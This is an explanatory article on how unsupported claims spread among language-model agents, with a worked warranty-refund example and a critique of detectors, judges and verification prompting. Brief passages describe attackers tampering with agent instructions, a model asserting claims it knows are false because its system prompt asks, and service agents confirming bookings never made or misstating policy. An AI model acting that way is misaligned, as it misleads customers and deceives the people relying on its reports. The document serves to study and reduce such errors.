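# Limiting the Spread of False Claims in Multi-Agent Dialogue Systems

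## How a false claim spreads through a conversation between models

A multi-agent dialogue system is software in which two or more language models exchange messages, with each other and often with people, to finish a task. One model may collect the facts of a case, another may compare them with a policy, and a third may write the answer. If one model states something that nobody has checked, the next model can build on it, and within a few messages the whole system may treat the statement as a fact, even if no agent lies. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) calls this result "collective false consensus".

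### Agents, turns and contexts

Suppose an electronics shop uses two agents to handle complaints. A service agent writes to customers, and a claims agent helps it decide who qualifies for a refund. Each is a language model with a role (a written instruction such as "you assess warranty claims"), a context to read and a turn in which to speak or act. The AI company Anthropic defines an agent more narrowly, as a model that uses tools in a loop. That definition would exclude agents that only talk, which can also spread false claims.

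A turn is one contribution, in which the agent reads its context, produces a message or an action, and stops. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) from which the model generates its output. Context includes instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and the message history.

The message history is the route by which one agent's mistake reaches another. Zhou, Wang and Yang, in *GUARDIAN*, a paper on detecting errors in groups of agents, write the reply of agent $i$ at step $t$ as

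$$r_{t,i} = \phi_{t,i}(p_i,\; q,\; R_{t-1})$$

where $p_i$ is the agent's own prompt, $q$ is the question put to the group, and $R_{t-1}$ is the set of replies that other agents gave one step earlier. Whatever those agents wrote goes into the function. No term records whether anyone checked it.

When a conversation grows too long, many systems have a model summarize it and then continue from the summary, and in some designs helper agents return only a short summary of their work. These summaries make the problem worse because they can easily keep a claim but drop the name of the agent that made it. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe how a later reader can then no longer tell whether a detail came from an early agent or whether a later one added it. The missing information is the claim's provenance, meaning where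 it came from, what supports it and which agents passed it on.

### Why text in the context becomes a premise

An agent that disputed every line of its context would be useless. The service agent receives the order number, the customer's name and the date of purchase as text and sensibly uses them, but an unchecked claim reaches it in the same form.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which some agents read a misleading passage. These agents are not warned that the passage may be false, and they treat it as part of the task. Their peers then use what they write as evidence. Becker and colleagues also point to a case from digital forensics in which an examiner's interpretation of some Windows timestamps rests on an unsupported premise about the operating system's default settings. Most models confirm the interpretation,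 although they have the knowledge to object. Models can evidently check whether a conclusion follows from a premise without checking the premise itself.

Linguists have long described something similar in people. A *presupposition* is information that a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) uses the classic example. Peter, who thinks that France has a king, asks Mary how old the king is. If Mary answers "65", she adds the king to their *common ground*, the set of things that both speakers treat as settled, and Peter becomes more confident in his false belief. A hearer who doesn't know whether France has a king may adopt the belief to keep the conversation going, which linguists call *accommodation*. Mary could instead say that France has no king, which would be a little embarrassing for both of them.

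Accommodation is mostly harmless among people and saves a great deal of time. Lachenmaier and colleagues argue that a language model should say when it cannot verify a presupposition, rather than accommodate it silently. However, *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) notes that even models trained for this purpose have trouble spotting and refuting false or unverifiable premises.

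The wording of a claim matters too. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein find that the strongest influences on sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user against the facts, are how confidently the user states an opinion, whom the user attributes it to, and whether the user presents it as shared with the model. They study what users say to models, so applying the result to messages between agents is an inference, but a natural one, since agents also tend to state claims flatly, write under a job title, and refer to "our" case.

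### False claims and unsupported claims

Unsupported claims are easily confused with false ones. An *unsupported claim* is a factual statement that the evidence available in the dialogue does not back, though it may still be true. A *false claim* contradicts the established facts, or the reference answer where a test supplies one, even if the evidence in the dialogue supports it.

Suppose the service agent hasn't seen the shop's warranty but says it covers water damage. That claim is unsupported even if it is true. Quoting an out-of-date page from the shop's website would give the claim support, but it could still be false.

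Cao and Dou use unsupported claims in this strict sense. They take statements from FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia, and keep only those marked "not enough info", which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. They therefore point out that a later agent that contradicts such a claim has not necessarily said anything false. Jamshidi instead counts a claim as a hallucination only if it is both unsupported and incorrect, which excludes unsupported claims that happen to be true.

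For somebody building a system, the strict sense is the more useful one. While the conversation is running, nobody has the reference answer, but a program can at least ask whether anything in the context backs a sentence. The price is that a rule against unsupported claims will also stop some true ones. (How to turn either notion into a number is a matter for the next section.)

An agent can also draw an unsupported conclusion from true evidence. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that receive accurate fragments, add their own connections between them, accept those connections as established and pass them on. In the shop, the service agent might know that the tablet is sold as splash-resistant and that another customer with a wet tablet got a refund last month. Both facts could be true even if the warranty doesn't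 cover water damage.

### Accidents and attacks

Errors also differ in how they enter a conversation. Zhou and colleagues distinguish *hallucination amplification*, where a model invents something and the others adopt it, from errors that an attacker plants. They illustrate the accidental kind with three agents writing a biography of the computer scientist David S. Johnson. One agent says his doctorate was in computer science, when it was in mathematics, and in the next round all three biographies contain the mistake. An attacker can corrupt an agent, for instance by tampering with its instructions, so that it changes a date from 2016 to 2015, or can alter a message as it passes between uncorrupted agents.

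Becker and colleagues call a system *benign* when every agent follows the protocol and none means to deceive. False claims can still arise in a benign system if a search returns a bad page, or if a model misreads a good page or makes something up. According to the work on truthful evidence, a malicious user can also start a rumour without stating anything false, by supplying accurate fragments that the agents then combine into a false claim.

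The two kinds of error call for partly different defences. Securing the channel between two agents stops forged messages but not accidental errors. Once a claim is in the receiving agent's context, however, it looks the same whichever way it got there. *Injection* will therefore mean the first appearance of an unsupported claim in a dialogue, whether accidental or deliberate, although Zhou and colleagues use "error injection" only for attacks.

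### A warranty claim in four turns

In the shop, neither agent has the text of the warranty in its context. A customer writes in about a tablet.

| Turn | Writer | Content of the message | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer, to the service agent | The tablet died after a glass of water spilled on it. A receipt and a photograph are attached. The customer wants the money back. | None |
| 2 | Service agent, to the claims agent | The tablet is three months old, and the warranty covers water damage. | Injection |
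| 3 | Claims agent, to the service agent | Agreed, the warranty covers water damage, so the customer qualifies for a refund. | Endorsement |
| 4 | Service agent, to the customer | The warranty covers water damage, and the shop will refund the full price. | Repetition |

The labels follow the instructions for human annotators in *Suppressing echo cascades in language-model agents with multi-critic plan selection*, by Cao, Li and colleagues. "None" applies where the available evidence supports the claim or where the message makes no factual claim. Turn 1 is labeled "None" because a photograph and a receipt support the customer's account. Turn 2 contains two claims. The tablet's age follows from the receipt, but the statement about the warranty has no basis in anything that either agent has read, so it is the injection. Labels therefore apply to individual claims rather than whole messages,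 even if a table can show only one label per message.

*Endorsement* means that a different speaker affirms an unsupported claim or builds on it. The most obvious kind is explicit agreement, as in turn 3. Cao and colleagues distinguish three less obvious kinds, all of which a filter that looks for the word "agreed" would miss. The claims agent could have asked whether the customer had already received the warranty form for water damage, which presupposes that the warranty covers such damage. It could have hedged by answering that the warranty probably covers spills. Or it could have moved straight on to the amount of the refund, accepting the claim by not challenging it.

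*Repetition* means that the original speaker restates the claim without new evidence, as the service agent does in turn 4. Between turns 2 and 4, it received no new information about the warranty, only the claims agent's agreement. That agreement would count as further evidence if the claims agent had reached it independently, but it was based only on the service agent's own statement. Jamshidi describes the same loop in larger groups, where a claim enters a neighbour's context, serves as evidence there, reappears in the neighbour's output and gains credibility with each cycle. Agreement among agents therefore does not show that a claim is true, because they can converge on a mistake.

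The claim may also persist after the conversation ends. In *Cohesive Conversations*, Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) examined the records of a simulated village of language-model agents with memories. One villager, Jennifer, told another, John, that she had no interest in politics. John later told a third villager that Jennifer was running for mayor. Chu and colleagues observe that such inventions remain in the agents' memories and can eventually become true within the simulated world. If the shop's system stores "the warranty covers water damage" as a note, both agents will have the claim in their contexts before the next customer with a wet tablet starts a conversation.

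### Reaching the goal and failing anyway

Now suppose the printed warranty excludes liquid damage. The claim was false as well as unsupported, and the shop has promised money it does not owe. It must either pay or break its promise.

The agents agreed, the customer got what she asked for, and the system closed the case, so a test that checks only whether the complaint was resolved would record a success. Cao and colleagues built one of their sets of test dialogues to catch cases like this, where the parties reach the nominal goal by agreeing on an unsupported premise. They score these dialogues by *actionable accuracy*, the share of episodes that reach the goal with no invalid moves, no norm violations and, in this set, no failures of factual support.

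A *norm violation* is a breach of a rule of conduct, such as the rules against threats, deception or leaking private data. The four turns contain none. Cao and colleagues list deception among their norms, but they define it by intentional fabrication, concealed persuasion or impersonation, and the service agent did none of these. A system that screened messages only for bad conduct would have let the whole exchange through. If the warranty had covered spills, the refund would have been correct by luck, and the dialogue would still have failed the test of support.

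False successes also occur without any false premise about the world. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that confirmed a widower's $771 booking but never made it. The benchmark rewarded the episode because the conversation ended before the booking could go through.

### Where each method would act

The warranty would have settled the case, but neither model had it in its context. Only rereading the conversation can at best get the claim withdrawn or turned into a question, while fetching the warranty can get the right answer.

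*Verification prompting* tells an agent to cite evidence and try to refute its own plan before it replies. It would apply to the service agent just before turn 2 and to the claims agent just before turn 3. *Revision* treats turn 2 as a draft, has a model look for faults in it and sends a corrected version. Chu and colleagues use a similar loop that screens, diagnoses and regenerates each utterance. *Best-of-N sampling* generates several candidates for a turn and has a judge, a language model prompted to grade them, choose one. The judge could choose a version of turn 2 that asks for the warranty text over the one that asserts the cover. *Separate critics* are models other than the speaker that score each candidate on factual support and other criteria when a reply is being chosen. A low score could keep the claims agent's "agreed" out of turn 3.

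*Discussion among agents* would take place between turns 3 and 4. More agents would debate the case and settle it by vote or consensus before anyone promises a refund. *Claim tracking* would start at turn 2. The system could attach a provenance record to the sentence about the warranty, or follow the sentence through the network of messages, as Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do with a model of how errors spread. It could then flag or block the sentence before it reaches the customer in turn 4.

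## Measuring unsupported claims, acceptance and norm violations

A person can label the four turns of the warranty dialogue in a minute or two, but comparing systems over thousands of turns requires a program. Cao and colleagues at the company Hill Research built one to evaluate CascadeGuard, their system that uses separate critics to help choose replies. They publish the program's settings in enough detail for a reader to work through it by hand, which is a good way to find its weak points.

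### How the detector works

The detector combines an embedding model with an entailment model. The embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four steps.

1. *Extraction.* The program splits each message into sentences and takes claims from one sentence at a time.
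2. *Clustering.* It merges claims whose embeddings lie within a cosine distance of 0.15 (identical texts have a distance of 0). "The warranty covers water damage" and "water damage is under warranty" should end up as one claim.
3. *Support.* The entailment model compares each claim with the evidence in both directions. A claim passes if the evidence implies the claim and the claim implies the evidence, each with a probability above 0.7.
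4. *Endorsement.* If another agent writes something within five turns that implies an unsupported claim, with a probability above 0.6, the program records an endorsement.

The propagation rate measures how often endorsement or repetition follows within those five turns.

The third step is unusual because it requires entailment in both directions. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, uses a one-way test, which checks only whether the evidence implies the claim. Two-way entailment tests whether two texts mean the same thing, but a claim normally contains less information than its evidence. For example, a receipt showing a date, a model and a price can establish when the customer bought the tablet, but the date doesn't imply the price. Taken literally, the two-way rule would therefore make the claim about the date count as unsupported.

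Terse writing also makes entailment tests less reliable. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, applied an entailment test to pairs of texts that were equivalent by construction. The test missed the equivalence in 2.9% of the pairs at the lightest level of compression, 28.6% at the next and 50% at the third. Claims that agents exchange in clipped notes may therefore look less well supported than they are.

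### Counting the warranty dialogue by hand

In turn 2, the service agent wrote that the tablet is three months old and that the warranty covers water damage. If the program treats that sentence as a single claim, it correctly finds the claim unsupported. But it misses the clearest endorsement in the dialogue, the claims agent's reply in turn 3, because that reply doesn't mention the tablet's age and so doesn't imply the whole claim.

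Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, use a language model to extract claims from an entire turn rather than sentence by sentence. The model receives the earlier conversation and instructions to spell out presuppositions and resolve pronouns. When they put sentence splitting back into FActScore, an older fact-checking method, its accuracy fell by between 4.4% and 11.7%, depending on the model and the dataset. Resolving pronouns matters because an entailment model given only "it covers water damage" cannot determine what "it" refers to. According to *BiCon-Gate* (2026), 42.1% of the claims in DialFact, a dataset for fact-checking dialogue, contain at least one pronoun.

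The program also needs a rule about what counts as evidence. If every earlier message counts, turn 2 supports turn 3, and the program treats the agents' mistake as supported. Lewis and colleagues allow verified claims from earlier turns as evidence but exclude unsupported ones. The entailment model reads only text, so the customer's photograph cannot support anything until someone describes it in words.

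Suppose a perfect detector avoids all these problems. Leaving aside the refund, which is first a conclusion and then a promise, the dialogue contains three distinct claims, about the spill, the tablet's age and the warranty. The speakers state the first two once each and the third three times, for a total of five statements. Only the warranty claim is unsupported, so the unsupported-claim rate is 33% if we count distinct claims and 60% if we count statements. The propagation rate varies even more.

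| Denominator | Count | Propagation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1 of 1 spreads | 100% |
| Messages | 2 of 4 endorse or repeat the claim | 50% |
| Statements | 2 of 5 endorse or repeat the claim | 40% |
| Distinct claims | 1 of 3 spreads | 33% |

Cao and colleagues don't state the denominator of their propagation rate in the abstract or supplement of the CascadeGuard study. In one of their human checks, annotators labeled 480 individual turns and found propagation of 10.8% in the dialogues without intervention, almost the same as the detector's 10.9%. This suggests that the rate is a share of turns, but that is only a guess.

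The denominator also matters when comparing methods. Persuasion-Conflict is a set of dialogues that Cao and colleagues built around contradictory claims. On these dialogues, CascadeGuard's propagation rate is 79% below a single model's (2.3% against 10.9%), but it also makes fewer unsupported claims (5.4% against 14.0%). If all four figures share a denominator, propagation per unsupported claim falls from 0.78 to 0.43, a reduction of 45%. If the propagation rate already has unsupported claims as its denominator, the reduction per unsupported claim is 79%.

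### What the human checks establish

Cao and colleagues had three raters label each of 624 claims as injection, endorsement, repetition or none of these. The claims came in equal parts from Persuasion-Conflict, conversational search and the cooperative cooking game Overcooked-AI. Agreement was 0.843 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. It was highest for endorsement (0.876) and lowest for repetition (0.791).

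These figures show that trained people understand the categories in the same way, but not that the detector agrees with them. The raters were also a selected group, since only 12 of 18 applicants reached the required 85% on practice items. *FECT* (2025), a study of claims about contact-centre conversations, reports similar agreement (0.82), but only after its annotators dropped the ambiguous cases. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025), three annotators labeling real conversations between people and chatbots reached only 0.591 on a related measure, Fleiss's kappa. Agreement on raw transcripts from a working system would probably be closer to this lower figure.

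The raters of the 624 claims also judged how much harm each claim could do, on a five-point scale from benign to severe. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with an automatic "propagation risk score", which Cao and colleagues derive from the detector's confidence values. This score differs from the propagation rate, so the correlation doesn't validate the rate. The correlation is also surprisingly high, because an entailment probability has no obvious connection to how much harm a claim could do. Cao and colleagues conclude in the abstract that the metrics "reflect genuine epistemic harm", but this check can't establish that.

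Better evidence about the detector itself comes from a manual audit of 400 claims. It found errors of 3.8% in segmentation, 2.5% in judging support and 4.8% in detecting endorsement. Cao and colleagues put the end-to-end error rate at no more than 7.2%, yet the three rates add up to 11.1%, which would be the total if no claim suffered two errors. If the errors are independent, the total is hardly lower:

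$$1 - (0.962 \times 0.975 \times 0.952) = 0.107$$

To get down to 7.2%, about 44 errors would have to fall on only 29 of the 400 claims. They might, since a badly cut sentence can upset every later step, but the supplement reports no such overlap. There is a simpler candidate. Leaving out segmentation gives

$$1 - (0.975 \times 0.952) = 0.072$$

which matches the published figure exactly. Perhaps the calculation skipped the first step. Without an explanation, 11% is the safer number to plan with.

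The worst-case analysis in the supplement is also hard to reproduce. Cao and colleagues calculate that detector errors could raise CascadeGuard's propagation rate from 2.1% to at most 3.6%. But if the rate is a share of all claims, and all of the detector's errors (7.2%) hide cases of propagation, the result is 9.3%. That assumption is extremely pessimistic, but appropriate for a worst case. The 3.6% figure must depend on a denominator or a further assumption that the supplement does not state.

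Cao and colleagues tried windows of 3 to 10 turns, moved both thresholds, and replaced the embedding and entailment models. The rates shifted a little and the methods always ranked in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on a particular threshold. However, every variant still tests for entailment, and agreement often takes other forms.

### Agreement that the detector misses

Cao and colleagues call the four kinds of endorsement from the warranty example *explicit agreement*, *presuppositional accommodation* (asking about the form for water damage), *hedged agreement* and *implicit acceptance* (moving straight on to the refund).

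An entailment model is best at detecting explicit agreement, but it can't interpret a bare "Agreed" without the previous message. A question about a form or a remark about the price is unlikely to pass the 0.6 threshold. In an example from Cao and colleagues, an agent answers an unsupported claim about a deadline with "That's an interesting point about Friday." The detector misses this reply, although it is weak agreement in context. It also misses any endorsement after the fifth turn.

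When two texts share many words, a measure can make the opposite mistake and count a claim as accepted when it was only repeated. A claims agent that writes "you say the warranty covers water damage, but where does it say so?" repeats the claim without endorsing it. Telling a reported statement from an asserted one is hard even for larger models. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models were about 65% accurate at judging whether a text asserted a given relation or only mentioned it.

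To measure what the detector overlooks, Cao and colleagues had 18 annotators label 840 pairs of claims by type of endorsement.

| Type of endorsement | Single model | CascadeGuard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | 6.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| Presuppositional accommodation | 4.2% | 1.3% | 69% |
| Hedged agreement | 3.6% | 1.6% | 56% |
| Implicit acceptance | 2.8% | 1.2% | 57% |
| Total | 17.4% | 5.5% | 68% |

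The totals are well above the detector's propagation rates of 10.9% and 2.3%, but the gap does not measure the share of endorsements that the detector misses. Endorsement is only one part of propagation, so its rate cannot be the higher of the two when both have the same denominator. Yet annotators using the same taxonomy measured propagation at 11.2% in dialogues without any intervention, and in the check on 480 turns, people put endorsement alone at 6.5%. The 17.4% must therefore have a different denominator, probably the 840 pairs, in which case it depends on how Cao and colleagues picked the pairs.

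Comparisons within the table are safer. The detector's 79% reduction in propagation equals the reduction in explicit agreement, the type it detects best. People found a smaller reduction, 68%, across all four types. Explicit agreement made up 39% of the single model's endorsements but only about 25% of CascadeGuard's, so most of the endorsements that get past CascadeGuard are of types its detector detects poorly.

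### Entailment models on other dialogue data

The audit's 2.5% error in judging support looks very low compared with the error rates in independent tests. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested an entailment model on 2,000 dialogue responses from HaluEval, where about half the responses contain hallucinations. Although the model was trained partly on fact-checking data, it classified only 63.7% of the responses correctly. It caught 78.1% of the hallucinations, but four in ten of the responses it flagged contained none.

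The alarms would be even less reliable in a real system, because most claims there are supported. Cao and colleagues report that 14% of claims are unsupported for a single model on Persuasion-Conflict. At that rate, a detector with the same error rates as the one Faujdar and Kadvani tested would be right in only about one alarm in five.

Differences between the two studies explain some of the gap between 2.5% and 36%. HaluEval's false responses were written by a model instructed to make them plausible. Faujdar and Kadvani also scored whole responses, while Cao and colleagues scored individual claims, and they cut the evidence off at 800 characters. On long documents, doubling that limit improved detection, but doubling it again made detection worse because the input exceeded the model's configured length. Comparing every sentence with every chunk of the document worked better than either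 longer limit, but took about twenty times as many model calls. Even with these differences, the gap is too wide to assume that an error rate from one system's audit applies to another system.

### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge can read the whole conversation, which should help with pronouns and hints. Lewis and colleagues tested this on dialogues in which a speaker contradicts an earlier turn. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines the share of contradictions found with the share of flags that are correct, was 24.9 out of 100 when it judged extracted claims without the full conversation and 86.1 with the conversation. In one example, an assistant says in one turn that its brother is in the city and in another that he is out of town. The extracted claims could both be true if the assistant had two brothers, and only the conversation rules that out.

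A judge's reliability depends heavily on what it has to decide. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) uses a narrow question, whether a reply corrected a false premise. Its judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.83 to 0.86, about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. (Kappa, like alpha, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) The two judges agreed with each other at 0.96, so they apparently make many of the same mistakes, and a second judge is less of a check than it seems. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* also uses a narrow question, whether a response agrees with a stated claim, disagrees or stays neutral. Its judge reached an F1 score of 0.93 against the majority vote of three people.

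Broader questions go worse. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about policy, GPT-5.4 graded answers from 0 to 2. Its agreement with human raters was 0.40 on whether the retrieved text backed the answer and 0.14 on whether the answer was correct. The average grades for backing were nearly identical, 1.67 from the judge and 1.63 from the people. Anyone who had compared only the averages would have thought the judge excellent. (Kappa also tends to be low when most items get the same grade, which may account for part of this.)

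Judges have more trouble detecting claims that a source doesn't support than claims that it contradicts. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) had seven models check claims against legal decisions. GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted 1.18% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 9.55% of those that it did not contain, and the other models also accepted more of the second kind. The warranty claim is unsupported rather than contradicted, because no text in either agent's context mentions water damage.

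Human labels can also be wrong. When Lewis and colleagues' annotators relabeled part of four existing dialogue collections claim by claim, they disagreed with the original labels on 26.4% of turns, mostly because they found unsupported claims that the original annotators had missed. A judge that correctly flags such a claim may therefore be marked wrong when scored against the original labels.

### Correcting a measured rate

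If people label a sample of the judge's decisions, simple algebra can remove part of the error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the correction for accuracy scores, but it applies to any yes-or-no measure, including propagation. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $q_1$ the probability that the detector flags a real case (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the probability that it passes a harmless one (its specificity). The measured rate is then, on average,

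$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

A detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.97 will measure propagation rates of 10.7% and 4.5% for two systems whose true rates are 10% and 2%. The true rates differ by a factor of five, but the measured rates differ by a factor of less than two and a half, because most of what the detector flags in the second system is false alarms. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity recovers the true rates as long as both are known.

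Estimating them takes many labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a weaker judge, it took about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. That would still be too wide to distinguish 2% from 5%.

A more serious difficulty is that a detector can judge one system more accurately than another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that 0 means useless and 1 means perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when grading those from Gemma 3. Applying the same correction to both models can make the better one look worse, with apparent confidence.

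CascadeGuard may be an example of this. On one of the search tasks, 14.8% of its answers contained an explicit expression of uncertainty, against 8.4% for a single model, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can overlook hedged agreement. If the judge's sensitivity dropped from 0.8 to 0.4 for such a system, a true propagation rate of 4% would give the same reading, about 4.5%, as a true rate of 2% did before. Fiedler's remedy is to check the judge against human labels for each system separately, which takes more work but is the only way to find out whether its sensitivity has changed.

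### Five classes of norm violation

A reply can have full factual support and still be a threat. Cao and colleagues therefore count norm violations separately, in five classes.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harm | Harassment, hate speech, threats, encouraging self-harm |
| Deception | Intentional fabrication, impersonation, hidden persuasion |
| Illicit guidance | Instructions for fraud or other illegal activities |
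| Privacy | Leaking personal data |
| Social contract | Coercion, intimidation, breaking agreed rules |

Each class has three levels of severity (minor, moderate and severe), but the headline figure is the share of episodes with at least one violation of any severity. An episode with one mild breach of an agreed rule therefore counts as much as one with a death threat. Longer episodes also have more chances for a violation. One game of Overcooked-AI involves 80 decisions and a Persuasion-Conflict dialogue at most 15 turns, so it is unwise to compare their rates.

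Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the classes have cultural limits. Annotators from the United States, Britain and Germany calibrated the severity levels. The taxonomy suits professional and educational exchanges in English and leaves out contested political and religious content. What counts as intimidation or hidden persuasion in a price negotiation surely varies from place to place, and a hospital or a law firm would need its own rules.

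Moving the taxonomy's boundaries changes the results noticeably. CascadeGuard violates norms in 6.1% of episodes under a strict version and 2.8% under a lenient one, while its actionable accuracy rises from 79.4% to 83.2%. The ranking of the methods stays the same, so the choice of taxonomy affects their scores more than how they compare. Cao and colleagues don't name the benchmark behind these figures. One would expect accuracy under the standard taxonomy to lie between the strict and lenient values, but it is 84.2% in Overcooked-AI and 76.4% in Persuasion-Conflict, both outside that range. The mean of the two, 80.3%, is within it, so the strict and lenient figures may be averages across the two benchmarks.

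### Actionable accuracy and what it hides

Actionable accuracy combines these measurements into one score. For $n$ episodes,

$$\text{AA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i\,(1-I_i)\,(1-V_i)\,(1-U_i)$$

where $G_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ reaches its goal, and $I_i$, $V_i$ and $U_i$ are 1 if it contains an invalid move, a norm violation or a failure of factual support. One failure of any kind reduces the episode's score to zero. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a study of agents that use the web, has a simpler relative called "completion under policy", which multiplies only completion and compliance.

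Cao and colleagues include the last factor, factual support, in Persuasion-Conflict but not in Overcooked-AI. They therefore use the same name for two different measures, and the one for dialogue is harder to satisfy.

Even there, the supplement doesn't define how much missing support counts as a failure. One baseline, a filter that rejects replies by fixed safety rules, reaches the goal in 55.4% of Persuasion-Conflict episodes and has an actionable accuracy of 52.0%, so all the extra conditions together disqualify only about one success in sixteen. Yet 13.6% of its claims are unsupported. At that rate, far more than one in sixteen dialogues of up to 15 turns would normally contain at least one unsupported claim, so the threshold must allow some.

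A composite score also hides why a system fails. The rule-based filter scores 52.0%, close to the 48.2% of a single model without any safeguard, yet the two fail for different reasons. The single model reaches its goal more often (62.8%) but violates norms in 21.2% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the filter.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software. In 2,640 trials with explicit prohibitions, agents respected every prohibition 91.2% of the time but met every requirement in only 66.8% of trials. In nearly three quarters of the failed trials, the agents broke no prohibition. Someone who saw only the 66.8% figure might tighten rules that the agents already usually follow.

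Reporting success and compliance as two separate rates doesn't show how often a system achieves both. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of tasks in one configuration and satisfied every constraint on the checklist in 19.0%. In at least 24.6% of all tasks, then, it completed the task but broke some constraint. The true share could be higher, since some of the compliant runs may have failed the task.

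Only a record of each episode can show whether an agent broke procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* examined 32 episodes in which GPT-5, acting as an airline's service agent, received full marks on the benchmark but a judge flagged a breach of procedure. On inspection, 30 of the 32 were real breaches. Eleven involved misstatements of the airline's policy, such as what its insurance covers.

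## Prompting a model to check claims before it replies

Verification prompting needs no training and no second model, so most developers will try it first. The more often a model already questions claims without the prompt, the less the prompt can help.

### How often models accept a false premise

Models differ widely in how often they reject nonsensical questions. BullshitBench v2 consists of 100 questions that combine real technical terms into nonsense. Arena, a platform that compares models, reports that the share of clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three judges, had the highest share, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%. Newer models aren't reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 37%, and the changelog of petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* repository lists 34 clear rejections for the chat version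 of GPT-5.5.

A shop's agents will encounter plausible false claims more often than nonsense. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* tests models on about 13,000 claims, each phrased in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With reasoning enabled, models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When the user demanded an article, that rose to 37% to 70%. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

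Model size also matters. Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of false premises, while the much smaller Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7%, according to figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, reproduced in hugobowne's notes, *Honesty & Hallucinations*. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on users' own devices did even worse, inventing answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise.

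These tests all put the false premise into a user's question, so for messages between agents the rates are only a first guess.

Instructions can also make a model less honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model asserting claims that it recognizes as false in its reasoning, because the system prompt calls for them and the harm seems low. A role description such as "always support your colleague's findings" could therefore override a verification instruction later in the prompt.

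### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard procedure. One model writes a draft, writes questions to test the draft's facts, answers them, and then rewrites the draft using the answers. The model was Llama 65B, which is long obsolete, and it had no documents or search engine, so it answered every question from memory.

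A model can correct itself without learning anything new because models answer a narrow question better than they write a long list. When Llama 65B listed, for example, politicians born in a certain city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of separate questions about each name correctly. In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg in a list of politicians born in New York, but correctly answered "Chicago" and "Boston" when asked where each was born.

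The check only works if the model doesn't copy its answers from the draft. A model that can see "Hillary Clinton" on a list of New Yorkers is more likely to say that she was born in New York. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways of running the third step. In the *joint* version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt that includes the draft. In the *two-step* version, it answers all the questions together in a new prompt without the draft. The *factored* version gives each question its own prompt, so that one wrong answer can't influence the next. *Factor+revise* adds a separate prompt in which the model compares each answer with the draft before rewriting it.

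| Version | People by city (precision) | Wikipedia categories (precision) | Biographies (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Precision is the share of listed names that are right, and FActScore is the percentage of facts that a reference source supports. Hiding the draft helped on every task, but on biographies it added only 2.9 points, while the separate comparison added another 7.7. Builders who copy the method often hide the draft, but it is also worth giving the comparison its own prompt.

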